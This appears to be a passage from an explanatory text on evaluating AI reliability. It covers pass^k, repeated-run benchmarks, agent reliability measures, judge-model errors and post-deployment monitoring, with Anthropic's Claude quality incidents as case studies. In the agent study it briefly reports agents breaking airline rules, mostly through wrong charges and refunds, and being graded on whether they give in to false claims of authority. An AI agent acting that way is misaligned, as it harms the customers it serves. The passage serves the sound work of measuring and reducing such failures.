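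### Whether people use confidence well

Confidence scores and referrals reduce errors only if people make better decisions with them. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Their participants predicted whether people described in census records had high incomes, with advice from a model that was about as accurate as they were. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its advice more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final decisions were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't see it. One likely reason is that the participants had no useful knowledge that the model lacked, so they couldn't correct its low-confidence answers.

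Radiologists are in a better position because they have years of training and can look up a patient's history and earlier scans. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about hospitals, but it shows that sensible trust in a model isn't enough to improve results.

A confidence score can also do harm. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise number too much, even when calibration is good on average. In the tumour example, 50 wrong answers would appear with a confidence of about 99.8%, and a busy radiologist might well accept them.

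Before relying on the scores, the hospital can test this by having radiologists read the same images with and without the confidence displayed, in random order and several weeks apart, and comparing missed tumours, false alarms and reading time. The images should include some that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, since referral can't catch those errors.

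## Testing generative models and agents over repeated runs

Language models and the agents built on them often respond differently to the same input, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same answer, with the same confidence, whenever it receives the same image. An assessor therefore has to run each task several times to measure how consistent a language model or agent is.

### Why results vary between runs

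A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a less likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, but the same prompt may still produce different text, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) notes. One cause is that computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which a server adds numbers can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

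Agents have more opportunities to vary because each step depends on the ones before it. An agent that words a web search slightly differently may get different pages and reach a different answer.

Comparisons based on one run can be wrong. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares agents that diagnose the causes of faults in computer systems. With a weaker model called Luna, one agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three passes over the same set. A second agent solved between 66% and 71%, so running each agent once could have ranked either one first.

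*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no failures in a small sample of runs may still fail sometimes. By the equation behind the rule of three, five successes in five runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 45%.

The timing of the runs matters too, because a provider may change a model without telling its users. *GardenBench* (2026) gives the same model the same prompt at the same time of day on different days, which can reveal changes that five runs in one afternoon would miss. Assessors should also test at the temperature users will get, since a temperature of zero may make a system look more consistent than it will be in use.

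### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose the hospital in the tumour example wants an agent to book follow-up scans. It tests two candidates, and both succeed in 90% of runs. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task. Agent B succeeds on the same 90% of tasks in every run and always fails the rest.

Two measures distinguish these agents. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with a chance p of success on each independent attempt:

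pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The assessor calculates each measure task by task and then averages over the tasks. With five attempts, the two agents look very different.

| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Taking the overall average first and then raising that 90% to the fifth power would give 59% for both agents, which is wrong for agent B.

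Agent A is the better choice when software can check each result and failed attempts do little harm, as when an agent writes code that must pass automatic tests. Agent A will almost certainly succeed within five attempts, while agent B will never complete its tenth task. For booking scans, agent B is probably better, because a wrong booking may go unnoticed until the patient arrives, and staff can learn which kind of booking agent B gets wrong and make those bookings themselves.

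If an assessor has more than k runs of a task, the best estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in five runs out of six. There are 15 possible groups of four runs, and five of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. The simpler calculation, (5/6)⁴, gives 48% and overestimates pass^4 on average.

*GardenBench* cites a finding that an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. The eight-run score would be 1.7% if every task had a 60% chance of success, and 60% if the agent always completed the same 60% of tasks. An agent that scores 25% must therefore complete some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

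### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether models answer simple questions correctly every time. The test, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

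*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test whose main measure is family pass^4. A model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers sampled each prompt six times and gave the models no web search or code.

Of the 18 models tested, the top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

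Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass 61% of families. The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in particular families. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning before answering helped much less with these than with mistakes involving text and symbols.

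The 85.8% does not estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that models had failed. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure looked absurd. This excluded simple questions that all five models always answered correctly, and there may be a great many of those. The choice of models may also affect comparisons between companies. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so if new models share the weaknesses of their predecessors, the selection would favour OpenAI.

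The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. At least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' scores. A fair comparison would require people to answer whole prompt families four times.

The exam's confidence intervals properly account for related questions because they come from resampling whole families of prompts, not single prompts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). With 136 families, the margin of error on GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% is roughly 4.5 points either way, so small differences between the leading models could be due to chance. The developers also keep 432 of the prompts private, which makes it harder for companies to train on the answers.

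### Twelve measures for agents

Humanity's First Exam covers single answers given without tools. Rabanser and colleagues cover agents, and divide their four dimensions of reliability into twelve measures. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
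| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's list of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
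| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUC of the agent's confidence |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
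| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with a violation |

Of the two measures of action, one covers the mix of actions an agent takes and the other covers their order. A coding agent might always read files, edit them and run tests, but in a different order each time. It would be consistent only on the first measure, and the changing order would make its work harder to review.

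The three robustness ratios are capped at 1, which biases them slightly downward. Suppose rewording has no real effect on an agent, and chance alone makes the ratio 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half. The cap turns 1.05 into 1, so the average score is 0.975 and the agent appears slightly sensitive to wording.

### How the researchers tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require agents to browse the web, read files or run code to find a short answer. People get more than 90% of GAIA tasks right. The second was the set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. In each of these, an agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should.

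The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models without built-in reasoning. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy. Agents tested on GAIA search the live web, so changes to websites may also explain some of the variation between their runs.

For the paraphrase test, another model, GPT-4o, wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The simulated airline customer used the same casual style throughout the conversation. The published protocol filters out stray formatting and rewrites shorter than ten characters, but doesn't mention checking that each version kept its meaning. If a rewrite dropped a necessary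 detail, the resulting error would count against the agent. GAIA marks answers by exact match, so even an unclear formatting instruction could cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

Some questions can't be reworded safely. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, excluded 14 questions from its comparison because they had no acceptable paraphrases. An assessor should have a person read the paraphrases, or at least those on which an agent's result changes.

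For the environment test, the researchers changed the form of the data but not its content. A departure time of 14:00 became 2:00 PM, for example, and a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

In the fault test, software interrupted each tool call with a probability of 20%. The most common faults were timeouts (30% of faults), server errors (25%) and refusals because of too many requests (20%). The test was milder than the 20% rate suggests because, in the published outline of the code, the test software retries an interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, then a 50%, then a 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. Only a tenth of those errors are incomplete, garbled or empty responses, which an agent could mistake for real data.

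After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, since most users of leading models can't see token probabilities.

### Small gains over 24 months

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where agents choose from a fixed set of tools, and less on GAIA's open-ended tasks.

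Outcome consistency was one of the weakest results. In an earlier round with 14 models, it ranged from 30% to 75%, according to *New Paper*, a post by the same researchers (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan). Agents tended to use similar types of action in each run but in a different order. On GAIA, they varied widely in how much time and computing they used. This makes costs hard to predict, since an agent that usually makes three tool calls might make 47 for the same request.

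Most agents scored close to 1 on the fault and environment tests, but these scores are less impressive because few faults reached the agents. Scores differed much more between models when the tasks were paraphrased. Rewording made little difference to most leading models on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to a small number of valid actions however the customer words it, whereas slightly misreading a GAIA question can make an agent search for the wrong thing.

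Newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were clearly better at estimating how often they would succeed overall (calibration). Their ability to tell which tasks they had failed (discrimination) improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA.

The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

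These results are limited mainly by the small number of τ-bench tasks and the use of only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so even with five runs of each task, the standard error of an agent's accuracy could be as high as 10 percentage points. A different scaffold might also give different results.

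Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but its progress may not be slow in absolute terms. The researchers calculate that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the trend excludes the models that lead Humanity's First Exam.

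### What the outcome-consistency score rewards

The formula for outcome consistency starts from the variance of a result that is either success or failure, p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

The hospital's agent A, which has a 90% chance of success on every task, scores 0.8², or 0.64. Agent B scores 1, because each of its tasks always turns out the same way. But an agent that fails every task also scores 1, since p is then 0 and (−1)² is 1.

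A small number of runs also inflates the score. An assessor doesn't know p, and has to use the share of successes in K runs, written p̂. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Here the quantity is 2p̂ − 1, which has an average of 2p − 1 and a variance of 4p(1 − p)/K, so:

expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For an agent that succeeds at random half the time, the first term is 0 and the second is 1/K. With five runs, it therefore scores 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0. Listing the possible results gives the same average.

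| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding gives 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2.

An assessor can remove this bias on average by multiplying the score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. With five runs, a score of 0.30 becomes about 0.13 and a score of 0.75 becomes about 0.69, so the correction widens the gap between consistent and inconsistent agents. Those were the lowest and highest scores in the 14-model round. They may need a further correction, because Rabanser and colleagues say in the published paper that readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated the calculation.

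They describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency partly depends on it. An agent with an average accuracy of either 95% or 5% must score at least 0.9², or 0.81, no matter how its failures are spread across the tasks. The score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 only when average accuracy is 50%.

This makes some results hard to interpret. Some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks, probably because they failed them every time, as the researchers suggest. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same project, reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. It attributes this to the larger models having more ways to solve a task, but repeated failure by the smaller models could also contribute.

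The researchers respond to the case of the always-failing agent by saying that nobody should read the outcome consistency score alone. They call for reliability profiles ["alongside accuracy, not instead of it"], and an accuracy of zero would expose such an agent. That is a fair defence of using the score to diagnose a problem, but it also means that a buyer shouldn't rank agents by outcome consistency unless their accuracy is similar. pass^k is safer for ranking because an agent that always fails scores 0.

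### Errors by model-based judges

Software can check some results exactly, for example by comparing the final database in τ-bench with the correct one. It can't easily check whether an agent was rude to a customer or gave in to a false claim of authority, so researchers often have a language model, called a judge, grade the record of the run.

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for both safety measures. It received the full record and a list of rules, with instructions on what to ignore, such as refusing a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that the study doesn't establish how reliable the judge is. The researchers list this among the study's limitations and plan to add human-validated safety measures.

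Even an accurate judge can greatly distort the measured rate of a rare failure. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of violations but also wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. It will flag 6.7% of all runs, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of those flags will be wrong. In Moshood and colleagues' tests with reworded harmful prompts, an even larger share of the flags were false alarms.

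If people have measured the judge's error rates on a sample, an assessor can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. But the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the assessor put that rate at 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise to about 3.1%. The people checking the judge should therefore grade a good number of runs that it passed, as well as those it flagged, without seeing its verdicts.

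Repeated runs can magnify a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of successful runs at random, an agent that never fails will appear to have a pass^5 of only 77%. If the judge makes the same mistake every time it grades a particular task, the agent will appear to fail that task consistently. To tell judge errors from agent errors, an assessor can have the judge grade the same record several times, since any change in the verdict must come from the judge.

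Using two model judges can also help, because cases where they disagree are good candidates for human review. Both models can still make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In *The LALA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen3 14B graded the same answers with the rubric that human graders used.

How researchers convert verdicts into scores also affects the results. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, the judge's instructions label a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high, with exposure of personal data as an example. But the harm formula treats scores up to 8 as medium and gives them half the weight of the worst failures. The published harm scores therefore look milder than the judge's labels would suggest.

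### Whether greater capability makes these measures redundant

An agent that succeeds every time is consistent by definition, and is perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. Some people conclude that developers should focus on making models more capable and that separate reliability measures are a distraction.

Rabanser and colleagues reply in an appendix that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Developers also keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its developer can identify and fix or block, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

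The difference between the hospital's two agents shrinks quickly as their average accuracy rises. At 90% accuracy, agent A's pass^5 score is 59% and agent B's is 90%. If both averaged 99.9%, with agent A's failures spread evenly and agent B's confined to one task in a thousand, the scores would be 99.5% and 99.9%. The objection therefore holds for the consistency of very accurate agents. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues say that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

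Newer evidence partly supports the objection. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* compares Luna with a stronger model, Sol, over three passes. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some passes and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Most of Sol's advantage came from solving the same cases more consistently.

Repeated testing is still necessary. Checking only whether each model could ever solve a case would have shown little difference between Luna and Sol. Humanity's First Exam shows the same pattern more strongly. All 12 representative models solved at least 98.5% of families when one success in four attempts was enough, but their family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Greater capability may well be what makes models more reliable, but an assessor still has to measure how reliable they have become.

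Long tasks also require an agent to be more accurate at each step. If each step has an independent 97% chance of success and the agent can't repair its mistakes, it will fail more than half of 23-step tasks. This calculation is pessimistic, since many agents can notice and correct some errors, but it shows why a score that is excellent for single questions may be inadequate for an agent.

An agent that makes 1,000 bookings a day with 99.9% accuracy will get about one wrong each day, and that error could cancel a cancer patient's scan. GAIA and τ-bench have far too few tasks to measure a failure rate that low.

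## Operational failures and monitoring after deployment

A model that did well in every test before deployment can still fail in use, because the data, software and people around it keep changing. Monitoring can show whether it still works and give staff time to step in when it doesn't.

### How a sound model fails in use

Many failures begin in the data feed. Suppose the hospital updates its image archive, and the new software stores brightness on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 4,095. The tumour classifier still uses the old scale, so it processes every image as almost black. It labels nearly all of them "no tumour", and it gives no error message because a dark image is still a valid input.

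In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who run machine-learning systems in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. They sort data errors by how easy the errors are to notice. Hard errors, such as swapped columns or a negative age, lead to obviously bad predictions, while soft errors, such as a few missing values, leave the predictions plausible. Drift happens when the inputs or the right answers change gradually after deployment, for example when a scanner loses a little contrast every month.

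Soft errors, which make data slightly wrong without stopping the system, can be expensive. In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe. One described a change to a database query at a company where the developers had deliberately not told the operations team about their decisions, to save time on coordination. Errors from such changes spread into business decisions, and the practitioner said the damage could have come close to millions of euros. The company then added automatic alerts for such discrepancies.

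Faults also occur in the serving system, the software that runs a model for its users. A newly trained model may need a newer version of an operation than the server has, so the server cannot load it. Staff will notice that quickly, but they are less likely to notice when a correct result arrives too late, such as after a patient has gone home.

A vendor that sells a model to a hospital may update it without warning. An update that improves average performance across hospitals can still make the model worse at one of them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that teams fit their prompts and tests so closely to one model that a newer one can break the whole workflow. Some teams therefore keep old models running beside the new ones.

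A deployed model can also bias its future training data. If the hospital does biopsies only on patients the classifier flags, it gets few confirmed labels for the tumours the classifier misses, and a retrained copy will probably miss them too. One of Shome's practitioners avoids this by retraining on a share of internet traffic that no model handles. A hospital can't leave patients unexamined, but it can have radiologists read a random sample of images without seeing the classifier's result.

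### Staff who over-trust or ignore the system

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. Pan, Hong and Xie list it among the conditions that let technical failures go undetected. They give no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how much it could matter. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of tumours and an attentive radiologist catches 80% of those, so together they miss 1%. If the radiologist comes to trust the classifier and only skims the images it clears, catching 20% of the tumours it missed, together they miss 4%, four times as many, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

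Staff can also trust a system too little. In the screening programme, only 16% of the classifier's alarms are correct, so a radiologist soon learns that most of them are false. If radiologists dismiss half the alarms unread, the alarms help them find fewer than half of the tumours, instead of 95%. Engineers also dismiss alerts about their own systems. One of Shankar's interviewees said that people ignore most alerts, and estimated that 90% need no immediate action.

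A hospital can't measure how much its radiologists trust a tumour classifier from agreement alone. Agreement on 99% of images could mean that the classifier is excellent or that the radiologists aren't checking its results. A better test is to mix in old images with known tumours that the classifier missed, and count how many of those tumours the radiologists catch. A sharp fall in the time they spend on images the classifier has cleared also suggests skimming.

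### The ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) is an early Google checklist for operational failures. It has 28 tests, seven in each of four groups.

| Group | Examples of what the tests require |
|---|---|
| Data | Software checks that each input has a plausible value, and the code that prepares inputs has its own tests |
| Model | Quality is good enough on important subgroups, and the team knows how quickly an old model gets worse |
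| Infrastructure | A new model handles a small share of real traffic first, and staff can quickly restore the old one |
| Monitoring | Inputs have the same values in training and in use, and prediction quality hasn't fallen |

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the results, and a full point if software runs it repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. If the hospital's team scored 5 for data, 4 for the model, 3.5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring, its final score would be 1. Breck and colleagues interpret this as a warning that the system may have serious reliability gaps. A score above 3 indicates testing strong enough for critical systems.

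The overall score is the lowest group total, so a team can't make up for poor monitoring with more tests of its data. But every test within a group counts equally, so a hospital could skip the one that matters most to it and lose only a point. Breck and colleagues matched the score bands to people's impressions of systems inside Google. They didn't test whether systems with higher scores fail less often, so the score is better evidence of good practice than of reliability.

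They also used the checklist to interview 36 Google teams. No test on it was used by more than 80% of the teams. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that created its model's inputs. Another realised that it could not tell if its global service was doing badly in a single country. Several assumed that a larger team, which supplied their data or ran their servers, would notice any problem. But the larger team may have different requirements, and a small system's errors can go unnoticed among a large one's.

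Breck and colleagues call a check for training/serving skew perhaps the most important test and the least common. Skew occurs when two pieces of code calculate the same input differently. For example, the code that prepares training data might average a patient's blood pressure over a calendar day, while the live system averages it over the past 24 hours. To find such differences, a team can record a sample of live inputs, recalculate them with the training code and check that the values are identical.

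Some teams that worked only with images or sound felt that many of the data tests didn't apply to them. Breck and colleagues reply that inspecting the raw data can reveal backgrounds that are suspiciously correlated with one label. The scanner's corner mark in the tumour images is an example of this problem.

The checklist is mainly meant for teams that continuously train their own models. Many teams now rent a language model from another company and write instructions for it, so they can't inspect the training data and may not control updates. Since 2017, teams have therefore added tests for every change of prompt or model, along with regular human review of live answers. Shankar's interviewees also keep changing their test sets. At one company, three people review a queue of all failed predictions once a week, and analysts collect similar cases for future tests.

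### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers were getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate faults. The table combines details from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

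| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August to 4 September | Worse answers, affecting 16% of requests in the worst hour |
| Servers with Google's TPU chips had a wrong setting | Opus 4 and 4.1, from 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, from 25 August to 2 September | Odd characters or broken code in some answers |
| A compiler, which translates code for a chip, had a hidden error | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks | The system picked weaker outputs too often |

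None of these faults was in what the models had learned. Anthropic ran the same models on three kinds of chip, and each fault's symptoms and frequency varied from machine to machine, so no single cause was apparent from the complaints.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem. The blog post *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company as saying this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a broken line of code and then repairs it still passes the test, but its user has a slower and more irritating session. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults occurred, unless users had submitted them as feedback. Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find and isolate the bugs.

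Averages make such faults hard to detect. A fault that affects 1% of requests and cuts accuracy on those from 95% to 50% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.45 percentage points, about the margin of error of a test with 10,000 cases. A test that runs only on healthy servers won't detect the fault, however many cases it includes. Comparing results by chip type and server group would be much more likely to reveal it.

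Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to lack ordinary software tests for parts such as the compiled code and was relying on more evaluations instead. The objection seems right for the compiler error, because a small test that compares one calculation with its known result needs fewer resources and is more precise than a quality score for a whole model. It applies less well to the routing fault, which appeared only in the behaviour of the live service.

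### Three product changes in 2026

Similar complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, all changes the company had made to the product.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. In internal tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many found the answers less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The software worked as intended, so this was a failure only by the users' standard of what the product should do.

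On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. The software should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so the agent worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness and repetition. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

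On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of the agent's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means 3 percentage points on a test that the agent passes 80% of the time, and each version attempts different tasks, then each version needs about 1,400 independent tasks for an even chance of detecting the difference.

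Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Specific examples that engineers could reproduce were much more useful than general complaints. InfoQ (2026) also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing sooner. The postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms in the two accounts match closely.

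To address the causes it found, Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version, test every change to the instructions on each model, and release risky changes gradually. The general lesson for a hospital is to give radiologists an easy way to report a strange result together with the image, because users may notice a fault before it appears on any dashboard.

### When component reliabilities can be multiplied

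Suppose a task passes through 20 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, and the task fails if any step fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is:

0.99²⁰ = 0.82, or 82%

Steps fail independently when a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another any more or less likely. Steps that share a server, a data feed or a model rarely fail independently. Suppose a task requires 20 steps to succeed, and each does so 99% of the time. If the only cause of failure is a server that goes down 1% of the time and stops all 20 steps, the task succeeds 99% of the time. At the other extreme, if no two steps ever fail on the same task, their failures add up to 20% and the task succeeds only 80% of the time. If we know only the success rate of each step, the task's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

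When every step in a chain must succeed, shared causes of failure usually make the chain more reliable than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests. They have the opposite effect when one component is there to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a classifier and a radiologist each miss 5% of tumours. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same tumour only 0.25% of the time. Now suppose 5% of tumours are faint, and each reader misses 80% of the faint ones and about 1% of the rest. Each still misses about 5% overall, but both miss 3.2%, about 13 times as many, even if neither copies the other, because the faint tumours are hard for both.

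Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so using one to check another gives less protection than it would if their failures were independent. They also describe a simulation of a self-driving car's perception software in which researchers injected errors into the parts that detect objects and locate the car. Models that treated the parts as independent fitted the results worse than models that did not, because an error in one part led to errors in others.

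The safest approach is to measure the whole system directly. The hospital can count how many tumours the classifier and radiologist miss when working together, instead of calculating the figure from separate tests. Where that is too slow, it should at least check whether the two fail on the same cases.

### What to log

A failure is hard to investigate if nobody recorded what the system received and did. For each image, the hospital should keep:

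- the time, the scanner and an identifier that leads back to the exact image
- the versions of the model and surrounding software, and the alarm threshold
- the classifier's answer, its confidence and how long it took
- what the radiologist decided, and any later diagnosis

The later diagnosis may take months to arrive, so the identifier has to remain available until then. The log also needs to count every image processed, because a failure rate can't be calculated from the failures alone.

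Privacy may limit what a team can log. One practitioner in Shome's study handles client data so sensitive that the team stores none of it and has to rely on weaker signals, such as user feedback. A hospital already stores its images under strict controls, so it can log an image's identifier instead of copying the image.

### Checking inputs and outputs

Software can check each image before the classifier receives it. If the brightness values fall outside the expected range or the scanner isn't on the approved list, the system should send the image straight to a radiologist. One practitioner in Shome's study stops the whole pipeline when data quality falls below a threshold, so that nobody acts on bad figures. In a hospital, stopping is safe only if enough radiologists are available to read the images without the classifier.

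Drift tests compare groups of inputs instead of single ones. The team can start with simple statistics, such as the average brightness and the share of missing values. It can also use a measure of the distance between two distributions. One that Shankar's interviewees use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ new share × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose three scanners used to supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the images, and this week they supplied 30%, 30% and 40%. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.6) + 0.3 × ln(1) + 0.4 × ln(2), or about 0.12. It would be zero if the shares had not changed.

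A drift test detects changes in the inputs, not whether those changes do harm. If the tumour classifier is equally accurate on all three scanners, a new mix of scanners doesn't matter. The test can also miss a harmful change. A new medical definition of a tumour, for example, changes the right answers but not the images. With enough data, even trivial changes are statistically significant. Comparing 10,000 images from this month with 10,000 from last month can reveal a change in average brightness of only 3% of a standard deviation. The alarm should therefore depend on the size of the change, and the team should set the threshold by testing how much the inputs can change before the classifier's accuracy falls unacceptably.

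Outputs are also worth checking because they are available immediately. In the screening programme, the classifier normally raises alarms on 5.9% of images. In a week with 2,000 images, that is about 118 alarms, and random variation alone would usually produce between 97 and 139. If the archive update makes every image dark, the count will fall sharply on the first day. One of Shome's practitioners, who works with insurance claims, has a similar alert that triggers when the system automatically approves a smaller share of claims.

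A hospital can detect silent updates by sending the same 500 stored images through the whole system every night. An image classifier normally gives the same results for the same images, so even one changed confidence score means something in the system has changed. A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the hospital has to compare success rates over repeated runs.

### Delayed labels and audited samples

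None of these checks measures accuracy, which requires comparing predictions with the correct answers. How long those answers take to arrive depends on the application. An online shop learns within seconds whether a customer clicked on a recommendation. One of Shankar's interviewees, who works in finance, waits at least two weeks for feedback and sometimes never gets it. Doctors may discover a missed tumour only when the patient returns with symptoms.

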